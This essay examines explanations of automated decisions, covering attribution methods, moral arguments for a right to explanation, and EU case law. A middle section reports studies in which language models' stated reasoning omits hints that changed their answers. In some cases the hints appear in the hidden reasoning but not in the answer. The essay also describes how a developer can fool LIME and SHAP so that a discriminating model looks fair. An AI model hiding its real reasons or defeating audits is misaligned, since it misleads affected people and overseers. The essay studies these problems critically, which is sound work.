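Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. One popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), approximates the model near one applicant with a formula simple enough to read. It generates many variations of her file, runs them through the model and fits a linear formula to the results, with more weight on the variations that most resemble her. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity that LIME minimises as a sum over all the variations x′, plus a penalty:

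Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for a variation, g(x′) is the linear formula's output, and π(x′) measures how close the variation is to the applicant. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of inputs the formula uses. The weights in the best formula are the explanation.

In this example, a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. If LIME tries one variation from each cell of the table, weights them equally and ignores the penalty, the best formula starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for a low income and 0.5 for high debts. It gives the applicant 0.75, people with one of the two problems 0.25, and people with neither −0.25. The formula correctly shows that both factors matter equally, but a simple sum can't show that the lender refuses only people who have both. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König,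 2026) measures LIME's local fit by the average squared gap between the formula's output and the model's. Every gap here is 0.25, so the average squared gap is 0.0625, where a perfect fit would give 0.

The result also depends on how much the variations differ from the applicant's real figures. If LIME changed her income and debts by no more than $1,000 each, the lender would refuse every variation and both weights would be zero. Those weights would accurately describe how the lender treats applications very similar to hers, but they would be no use to her.

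SHAP, the other popular method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It starts from a baseline, such as an approved applicant with a high income and low debts, and switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values. Each input gets credit for the change in output when its turn comes. Because the order can matter, the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. With two inputs there are two orders, so:

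income's share = ½ × [v(income) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(debts)]

In this formula, v is the output when the inputs in brackets have the refused applicant's values and the other inputs keep their baseline values. The lender refuses only when both income and debts have changed, so v(both) is 1 and every other v is 0. Income's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and debts get the other half.

The answer changes with the baseline, even though the refused applicant and the lender's rule stay the same. If the baseline is an approved applicant who also has a low income but few debts, debts get all the credit and income gets none, because only the debts differ. SHAP usually takes its baseline from many people rather than one. Suppose half of all applicants have a low income, a fifth have high debts, and the two are unrelated. The average output is then 0.1, and SHAP assigns 0.3 to income and 0.6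 to debts. Debts get twice as much only because high debts are less common than low incomes.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. To find one, a program typically searches for the file x′ that is closest to the real file x among those for which the model's output f(x′) differs from f(x). Huang and Grote note that this search takes little computation, requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, and gives a result that most people can understand.

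The refused applicant has two simple counterfactuals. The lender would have approved her if her recorded income had been $30,000, or if her debts had been $10,000. Either change is enough, which she couldn't learn from the Shapley values. A stricter lender might refuse anyone with a low income *or* high debts. Her Shapley values, measured against the same high-income, low-debt applicant, would again be one half each, but she would have to change both her income and her debts to be approved.

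Which counterfactual is "closest" depends on how the program measures distance. Raising the applicant's income to $30,000 changes it by $3,000, or 11%, while cutting her debts to $10,000 changes them by $2,000, or 17%. A program that measures in dollars would report the change in debts, and one that measures in percentages would report the change in income. Huang and Grote doubt that there is a sensible general measure. The program also doesn't account for how the applicant could make the change. Huang and Grote cite Karimi and others, who point out that counterfactuals often ignore how one fact affects another. For example, she might have to borrow money for a car to earn more, which would raise her debts.

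Another method, Anchors, looks for conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same. Freiesleben and his co-authors define an anchor's precision as the share of nearby files meeting its conditions that get the same decision as the original. For the refused applicant, the anchor "income under $30,000 and debts over $10,000" has a precision of 100%. This anchor comes closest to recovering the lender's rule, though an anchor for a more complicated model may hold only for files similar to one person's.

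All of these explanations describe the model correctly, but none shows whether the recorded income was right. The Shapley values would be the same if she really earned $27,000. The counterfactual about income would alert her, because she knows she earns more than $30,000, but the one about debts would not. Huang and Grote describe a similar mistake in a mortgage application and conclude that the bank would do better to show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

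### Why the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

To measure how common this is, the researchers compared six methods on several models, including a neural network that predicted from seven facts whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were defendants for whom the two rankings of the seven facts were negatively correlated, meaning that facts ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, with 20 facts per applicant, and stronger still on news text. On images, however,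 LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely.

In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people from universities and companies conflicting explanations of the COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any method is wrong. In the loan example, income gets half the credit, a third or none depending on the baseline, and each figure is a correct answer to a slightly different question. But a refused applicant who receives a single chart can't tell which question it answers, and the lender could pick whichever chart looks best.

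*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce confusion, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods can produce the same misleading explanation.

Some instability seems unavoidable. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are correlated. Suppose the lender also records how long applicants have been in their jobs, which tends to rise with income. If the network relies mainly on income, retraining it on the same data could produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on time in the job. A faithful ranking would have to change with the model, so it wouldn't be stable. Leaving the two inputs unranked would avoid this, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

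### A limit on what attributions can show

A more practical worry is that people use attributions to answer questions that attributions can't answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

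Suppose a model gives an approval probability of 30% at the applicant's recorded income and 70% at the baseline income, with everything else equal. Any complete method must then give income a share of −40 percentage points. Two different models could fit these figures. In one, the probability rises steadily as income increases from her level to the baseline, while in the other it first drops to 10% and then rises. A small raise would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second, even though income's share is the same in both.

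Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. A user who has only the attributions may need to judge whether a small rise in income would help or hurt. The user's worst-case chance of being right among models where the rise helps, plus the worst-case chance among models where it hurts, is at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The same limit applies to judging whether the model responds to an input at all.

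The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model of this kind, so it doesn't imply that every SHAP chart misleads. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer. The researchers also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against the models' actual behaviour. SHAP was close to random guessing at identifying which inputs matter and which way to change them. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but every method was about as good as chance on images.

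This also matters outside lending. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values to decide which patients a clinical trial could admit. The researchers took values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. But in the loan example, income gets a share of zero when the baseline applicant also has a low income, even though a higher recorded income would have reversed the refusal.

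Their alternative is to state the question precisely and then run the model many times. To find out how income affects the decision about this applicant, someone can rerun her file with incomes from $20,000 to $50,000 and see whether the decision changes. This is more reliable than reading the answer off a chart, but it requires access to the model.

### Explanations from someone with something to hide

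Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can build a model that decides purely by race or gender, even though LIME and SHAP usually rank harmless inputs as the most important. They demonstrated this with data on criminal defendants, loan applicants and crime in American communities. The deception worked less well on SHAP than on LIME.

The experiments don't show that any lender or court vendor has done this, but they do mean that a regulator can't treat a chart showing no sign of discrimination as proof that a model doesn't discriminate. This holds even if the regulator produces the chart by running standard software on a model the company supplies. Counting real decisions by race, as ProPublica did for COMPAS, would be a better test in such a case, because the trick hides the discrimination from the explanation methods without removing it from the decisions.

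### Do readable models cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build models people can read from the start, and that explaining unreadable ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. As Slack and colleagues summarise her objection, post hoc explanations may be unfaithful and show correlations rather than the original computation. For example, LIME's formula for the loan is wrong wherever it differs from the network, and if it never differed, the lender could use the formula instead.

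The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models often achieve higher accuracy than simple ones, though they cite this as background and didn't set out to test it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) instead questions whether a high-stakes decision ever requires an unreadable model, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for not even trying to build a readable one.

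For bail and credit, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. A two-fact formula matched COMPAS, and FICO's complex models were barely more accurate than its simple ones. But predicting whether someone will commit a crime is hard for any model. If the recorded facts contain little information about the future, a complex model can't be much more accurate than a simple one. These results therefore don't establish that choosing a simple model never reduces accuracy.

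Her claim is weakest for images, recordings and long documents. A face-recognition program works from thousands of pixels, none of which means anything by itself, so it's hard to see what a short readable rule would look like. A readable model can also be biased, as Amsterdam's welfare model turned out to be.

Most disputes don't require settling the general question. An agency that wants to use a complex model on tabular data can train a readable one on the same data and compare their errors on new cases. If the complex model is only slightly more accurate, the agency has little reason to use it. If it is much more accurate, people can at least debate whether the added accuracy justifies using a model that nobody can follow.

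### The reasons that language models give

Language models can explain their decisions in ordinary English, but their explanations may leave out something that affected the decision. Many write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Suppose the lender gives the applicant's file to such a model, which recommends refusal and cites her low income and high debts. Those reasons are relevant, but the recommendation may have depended on something else, such as her postcode. One test is to change only the postcode and run the file again. If the model now recommends approval, the postcode affected the recommendation, and the original reasons left it out.

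In a similar method, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice exam question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a more detailed account isn't necessarily more honest. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

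Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions and found 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not consistently more faithful, and the rate varied greatly with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
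|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge the two kinds of hint that most resemble material in an official file. A caseworker's note that a claimant is "probably lying", or a record of an earlier refusal, could sway a model in the same way as a professor's opinion or its own supposed previous answer. This is an extrapolation from exam questions, and the percentages may not carry over to benefit claims.

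The percentages are also uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study, nearly twice the figure in Anthropic's. Young suggests the figures differ because his hints were more explicit, his criteria were broader, and the model may have changed. His main figures come from using another language model to classify whether each piece of reasoning acknowledged the hint. A different automated method put the overall rate at 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Young compared these methods with each other but not with human readers. Both studies still found many answers whose reasoning left out an influence, so a stated reason needs testing.

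The affected person may see even less than the researchers did, because many models keep their longer reasoning separate from the answer that a user reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
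|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned a hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned a hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in only about a fifth of cases.

Part of the gap has a more ordinary explanation than the concealment Young's title suggests. The instructions asked the models to select an answer, not to list everything that had influenced them, so a short answer would naturally leave things out. The search is also crude, because some of its words, such as "consistent" and "evaluation", can easily turn up in a long text that has nothing to do with the hint. The result still matters for anyone who receives a machine-written refusal letter, because the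 letter may omit an influence that appears in the model's reasoning. An agency that uses such a model should therefore keep the reasoning as well as the letter.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. A consistent reasoner would not give both arguments. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

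Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that a model's written reasoning can help people spot bad behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the internal computation. That seems right for monitoring. An auditor who reads a thousand reasoning texts and finds fifty that mention applicants' nationality has learned something important. But even if none mention it, nationality may still have affected the decisions.

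Another method avoids relying on the model's account. Lyu and colleagues, whose work Young describes, have a language model translate a question into a short program, which a computer runs to get the answer. In the loan example, the model would extract the income and debts from the file, and ordinary code would apply the lender's rule. Anyone could check the code, and the applicant could compare the extracted figures with her payslips. This works only for decisions that can be written as rules, so it wouldn't help someone judge whether a claimant's story is believable.

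### Looking inside the model

Other researchers study the numbers inside a network as it runs. They can train a small program, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from those numbers before the model writes it. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues used probes in 2026 to show that models often commit to an answer early and then go on writing reasoning that is mostly for show. Young also reports a 2026 finding by Ye and colleagues that the text influences the answer less and less once a model is 70% to 85% of the way through its reasoning.

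A probe might predict a refusal from the model's internal state before the model has written anything about the applicant's debts. That would be good evidence that the later sentences about debt didn't produce the decision. But the probe predicts only the answer, so it wouldn't show whether the refusal was due to her income, her postcode or a caseworker's note, any of which could have been decisive.

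A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe might find an applicant's nationality in a network's internal numbers even if nationality has no effect on the output. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter those numbers and see whether the answer changes, and they need to know that they haven't altered anything else. This requires access to the model's internals, which the vendor of a closed system may refuse. Rerunning the file with a different postcode requires only permission to use the model, and it directly tests whether the postcode affected her result.

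## Whether affected people are owed an explanation

A lender that lets a refused applicant rerun her application with a different postcode helps her understand its decision. Whether the lender owes her this, or any explanation, is a moral question. It bears on the third premise of the original claim, that what humans cannot validate or understand must not decide people's welfare.

### The argument from self-advocacy

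An influential defence of a moral right to explanation comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. Her argument can be written out in five steps:

1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan around those rules and get mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque decisions by powerful institutions that people cannot avoid threaten this interest.
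3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. They do so at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. If a limit on decision-makers' freedom meets these conditions, people have a right to it.

The institutions include private ones, such as lenders, if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without.

One objection to the third step is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Although no employer explained its decision, this information was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer in the family. Unless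 they know why an employer thinks a test is relevant, they can't easily argue that it isn't.

Under the right Vredenburgh defends, decision-makers must state the relevant rules, the main reasons for them and what people generally have to do to satisfy them. They need not disclose every detail of a calculation or an official's private motives. For example, the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with a system that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned $26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, the system assumed she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight. It then treated benefits she was entitled to out of season as a debt. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

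That worked because the rule itself was wrong. A general description of the rule would not have revealed an error in one claimant's records.

### The argument from legitimate power

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the affected person. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that people with power also owe explanations to their whole political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives when they can't shape yours in return. The chief executive of Northpointe, for instance, could affect bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

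Lazar holds that people with such power must normally do more than use it for good ends. They must also stay within set limits, follow fair procedures and have a right to their power, typically because the community has authorised them democratically. He adds a publicity requirement, that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether these conditions are all met. He imagines a state that governs well but whose citizens could not find out whether it was acting legitimately. They could not hold it to account, and in his view people who can't tell whether others treat them as equals lack equal standing. Officials who rely on a computer system must therefore be able to explain it too.

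This last step is the easiest to dispute. The public could learn a lot from published error rates and purchasing contracts even if nobody could explain the model. Such records would show whether a court had the authority to buy a bail tool and how often the tool was wrong. They would be less useful for showing whether people were detained for reasons the law forbids.

### The argument from due consideration

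Suppose a judge decides whether to grant bail by flipping a coin, and tells the defendant so. The defendant has a true explanation that he can easily understand, but the judge has still wronged him. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) use this example in *What we owe to decision-subjects* to show that a duty to disclose how one decides is not enough. Decision-makers also have a duty of *due consideration*, which is a duty to respond properly to the person's moral claims when deciding. They have this duty even when they don't owe the person an explanation.

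An opaque system can lead them to violate it by ignoring evidence. In one example, a score rates a defendant as high-risk because of his long criminal record. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour, since removed, caused his past behaviour. The score ignores this, and it would be unfair for the judge to ignore it too, however accurate the score is on average.

A system can also use facts that it should ignore. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Such a rule may apply too rarely to show up in tests. Grant and colleagues imagine a bail tool that rates anyone called Aloysius as extremely dangerous. This rule would hardly change the tool's overall error rate. Decision-makers who can't find out what rules a system follows therefore have a reason to avoid it, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

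Grant and colleagues go further by imagining jurors replaced with computer models that reach the same verdicts by the same rules. They think this would still be wrong, because a fellow citizen ought to take responsibility for convicting someone. The objection also applies to readable models, so no explanation could answer it. It resembles Weizenbaum's view that computers ought not to do some tasks, and it will do little to persuade anyone who sees nothing wrong with the imagined jury.

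Dishaw, in *The Right to Justification* (2025), likewise thinks that self-advocacy alone cannot support the right. According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw holds that justifying an algorithmic decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. If so, a lender could not justify refusing an applicant just by showing that its model usually works.

### Do humans meet the same standard?

John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from machines than from people. Grant and colleagues accept much of this argument. Research that began with split-brain patients in the 1970s has cast doubt on whether people reliably know why they decide as they do, and those who do know may lie. Rejecting a model because it is opaque would therefore seem to require rejecting human judges too.

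Vredenburgh can largely avoid this objection because her right covers human officials as well as machines. Her opening example is Josef K., whom human officials in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. Holding people and machines to the same standard can mean demanding more of officials instead of less of machines. Some officials already have to give reasons. US agencies that propose a new rule, for instance, must explain it and invite public comments.

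Grant and colleagues reply that decision-makers often have a third option, a readable model, which avoids many of the problems of both opaque models and human judgment. This reply is strongest where readable models do about as well as complex ones, as with bail and credit. They also argue that people and machines can justifiably face different demands. Jurors may need to deliberate in secret to protect them from manipulation, but a model of a juror would not. That seems right, but it has to be argued for each kind of decision, so it doesn't show that machines should always be more open than people.

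### Can institutions provide explanations?

Another worry is that institutions cannot supply the explanations this right requires. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2024) argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, Taylor compares this to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car.

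But the applicant can ask the lender, which chose the model and should be able to say why. The right Vredenburgh defends is a right to know the rules and the reasons for them, and it doesn't require the model to have reasons of its own. This reply is incomplete, though, because if nobody can state the rule that a network follows, the lender can offer only a simplified version, which may be misleading. Vredenburgh accepts rough explanations for some benefits. But if a system distributes serious harms or entitlements without an explanation, and people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules, she would disallow the system rather than give up the right.

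Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right. According to a summary by MINT (2025), a research group both are affiliated with, they think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. It could be unnecessary, for example, when an agency wrongly refuses a claim. The claimant mainly needs the money, and she could get it without learning what had gone wrong if a second official decided every refused claim afresh.

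Vredenburgh answers that an appeals process does little for people who don't know whether they should appeal. This is convincing for ordinary appeals, which the claimant must start herself, but less so for automatic rechecks. An agency that reliably found its own mistakes would have less need to explain each decision to get errors corrected. The claimant would still need to know the rules to plan, for example before accepting a few extra hours of work.

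### Can people use explanations?

Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo object that people need statistical knowledge and familiarity with the field to interpret explanations of algorithms, and that one can't assume lay people have either. They would rather have independent institutions establish that models are safe, as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote, who report this proposal, reply that it leaves no role for the affected person's agency.

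The Idaho case supports only part of the objection, since the participants' lawyers could follow a formula that the participants could not. Vredenburgh's right to explanation therefore includes access to free experts and advocates. Welfare caseworkers used to provide some of this help. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Advisers who see many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could.

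Huang and Grote also favour caseworkers but leave open how much cost is acceptable. Free advice is a good remedy for lack of expertise, but it doesn't help much if the vendor keeps the rules secret or if even experts cannot work them out.

### Three test cases

Suppose a court can choose between an opaque bail score and a readable formula. For every 10,000 defendants, the opaque score leads to 300 needless detentions and the formula to 500. Vredenburgh's argument counts against the opaque score, because detention is a serious harm and defendants could not learn how to avoid a high rating. Lazar would also object, unless the benefit were overwhelming. Grant and colleagues would count the score's accuracy in its favour, because a harmless defendant has a claim not to be jailed, but they would worry about hidden rules like the one about Aloysius.

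The difficulty for all of them is that the court would needlessly jail 200 more people if it used the formula. Those people could reasonably object to losing their liberty so that others could have an explanation. With a gap this large, the opaque score seems preferable, provided that judges also listen to evidence like the neurologist's. But a formula using only two facts matched COMPAS's accuracy, so courts may rarely face such a large gap.

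If the court publishes a simple formula that barely predicts anything, each defendant can check his own score, but the court is still jailing people for no good reason. An explanation at least helps defendants challenge the formula, though Vredenburgh acknowledges that explanations achieve little without a way to appeal. Grant and colleagues identify the wrong more directly, arguing that a court that knowingly uses an uninformative score fails to give defendants due consideration, whatever it tells them.

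In the last case, which involves no machine, a welfare official refuses a claim because he dislikes the claimant's accent, but writes that her documents are incomplete. She can prove him wrong if they are complete, but if a form really is missing, the rule he cites applies and his motive stays hidden. Vredenburgh thinks that accountability does not usually require knowing a decision-maker's motives, because statistics can reveal unfairness. Here they might show that the official overlooks missing forms for other claimants. For Grant and colleagues, the official has already wronged her by relying on something he should have ignored.

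Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct does more for fairness and contestation than seeing how the algorithm works. This official's refusal could be acceptable under their standard if the form was missing. That seems too lenient if he enforces the rule only against people with that accent.

### Explaining a decision and justifying the system

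An explanation of one decision gives the affected person the reasons it went against her, while a public justification gives everyone the reasons an institution may use the system at all. A public justification can include test results, the system's purpose and the authority for adopting it. Vredenburgh regards public justification as more demanding than the right she proposes, because it requires reasons that all citizens should find reasonable.

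| Argument | What decision-makers owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The rules, the reasons for them and expert help | The affected person |
| Lazar | Enough explanation to judge whether they are using power legitimately | The political community |
| Grant and colleagues | A decision process that responds to the person's moral claims | The affected person |
| Dishaw | Reasons for the particular decision | The affected person |

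Lazar's argument mainly supports public justification. It also gives some support to individual explanations, because he thinks fair procedures let people see the evidence and reasons behind a decision against them. Vredenburgh's argument supports both, since people can't influence a proposed rule without knowing the reasons for it, or correct a mistake without knowing why the rule was applied. Dishaw's view most directly supports explaining individual decisions. So does Kolářová and Schmude's argument in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2026) that contesting a decision requires knowing its rationale, not just how the system works.

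An institution can explain its decisions to the people affected without properly consulting on or testing the system behind them, or do the reverse. Arkansas could have told every claimant exactly why its formula gave them fewer hours of care, but this would not have made up for adopting the formula without proper public notice. Even if it had consulted the public and tested the formula thoroughly, a claimant whose assessor had ticked the wrong box would still have needed to know the reasons for her own result.

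## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Legislators have written parts of these moral arguments into law, usually in a narrower form. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides the broadest right to an explanation. Since 2018 it has applied to most public and private organisations that handle personal data. It doesn't cover military operations, or police and criminal courts when they process data to prevent or punish crime, so it wouldn't apply to a European court that used a tool like COMPAS at sentencing.

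### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

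Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), someone subject to an automated decision can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide similar information without being asked.

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no rights by itself. Some scholars therefore argued early on that people had only a right to learn how a system works in general. They added that an earlier draft had included a right to an explanation of specific decisions, which legislators seemed to have dropped deliberately. Others replied that information is hardly meaningful if it leaves people unable to contest a decision.

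On the first reading, the lender would only have to tell the refused loan applicant from the earlier example that it considers income and debts. On the second, it would have to tell her that it refused her because her file shows an income of $27,000 and debts of $12,000, and she would see at once that the income is out of date.

### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores from another company, so it can be unclear which of the two has to explain them. In a German case, a lender refused a woman credit, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor and argued that the lender had made the decision.

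In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Without that ruling, the loan applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the agency could have said that it made no decision, and the lender that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

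The test depends on what the lender does with the score. A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, while one that often approves low-scoring applicants may not. In Europe, Workday's defence that employers make the decisions would probably likewise depend on what employers do with its software's output.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much the scoring company has to explain. The leading case on that question began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to judge that she couldn't afford it.

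The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. The agency had given the customer little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough. The City of Vienna had to enforce the ruling but refused, saying the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had supplied nothing further. The customer sued again. The information she had received was also puzzling, because it indicated that her credit was very good.

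A Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. He listed the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted it to disclose a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, because they can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. This ruling settles most of the early dispute in favour of the broader reading. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. According to the Court's press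 release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used and how.

Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. A system's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the Vienna court confirms that there were two results, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why the favourable one it showed the customer differed from the one behind the refusal.

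In the loan example, though, a counterfactual about the applicant's debts would not alert her to the wrong income. The judges answer that another part of Article 15 already entitles her to see and check her data. She should therefore ask for both the data and the explanation.

Checking the explanation itself is harder. The words "actually applied" mean that it must be faithful, but the judgment doesn't clearly entitle the customer to the formula or to the expert's list of other scores. Without them, she can hardly tell whether the agency's account is true. An authority or court with access to the system could find out, though the Vienna court needed an expert even to decide what to ask for.

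The judges also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. An organisation that says the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. This is a clear improvement on Eric Loomis's case, in which neither he nor the judge could see the weights behind his COMPAS scores.

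### The Dutch draft and language models

The court didn't say what happens if nobody can state the principles a model applied. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch regulator that examined the childcare-benefits model, addressed this problem in draft guidance in April 2026.

The draft requires two explanations, which the law firm Hogan Lovells describes in *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Before a decision, the organisation gives a general explanation of the kinds of data it may use and how much they count overall, usually on the application form or in a privacy statement. Afterwards, anyone who asks can get an individual explanation of the data used in their case, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores and how these led to the result. The organisation normally has a month to reply, with up to two more for complex requests, according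 to the trade publication PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

PPC Land also reports the regulator's examples. A letter telling an applicant that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1" is useless to her, but one saying that the amount she asked to borrow had the greatest effect is acceptable. In a Finnish case, a lender automatically refused a man a loan. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. A counterfactual like this can expose discrimination when it happens to include the characteristic behind it.

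The regulator sorts models by how easily people can explain them. Short formulas and small decision trees are easy to explain. Attribution methods such as SHAP, or counterfactuals, may make larger models partly transparent. The regulator writes that no technique yet seems to explain opaque models sufficiently. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, gives large neural networks as an example and concludes that organisations using them are unlikely to meet their duties.

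The draft does not ban these models outright but, as PPC Land describes it, an organisation must find out before using one whether it will be able to explain the decisions. If no adequate method for explaining them exists, it will nearly always find that it can't, so in practice the draft would keep language models from making important decisions without a human. An organisation could probably still use a language model to extract figures from an applicant's documents and let a readable rule decide.

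Asking the language model for its reasons would not help. The regulator gives the example of a model that outputs 3 as the square root of 9 and then generates the explanation that 3 times 3 is 9. That explanation shows that the answer is right, but not how the model arrived at it. The experiments with planted hints support the regulator, because the models' explanations often left out hints that had changed their answers.

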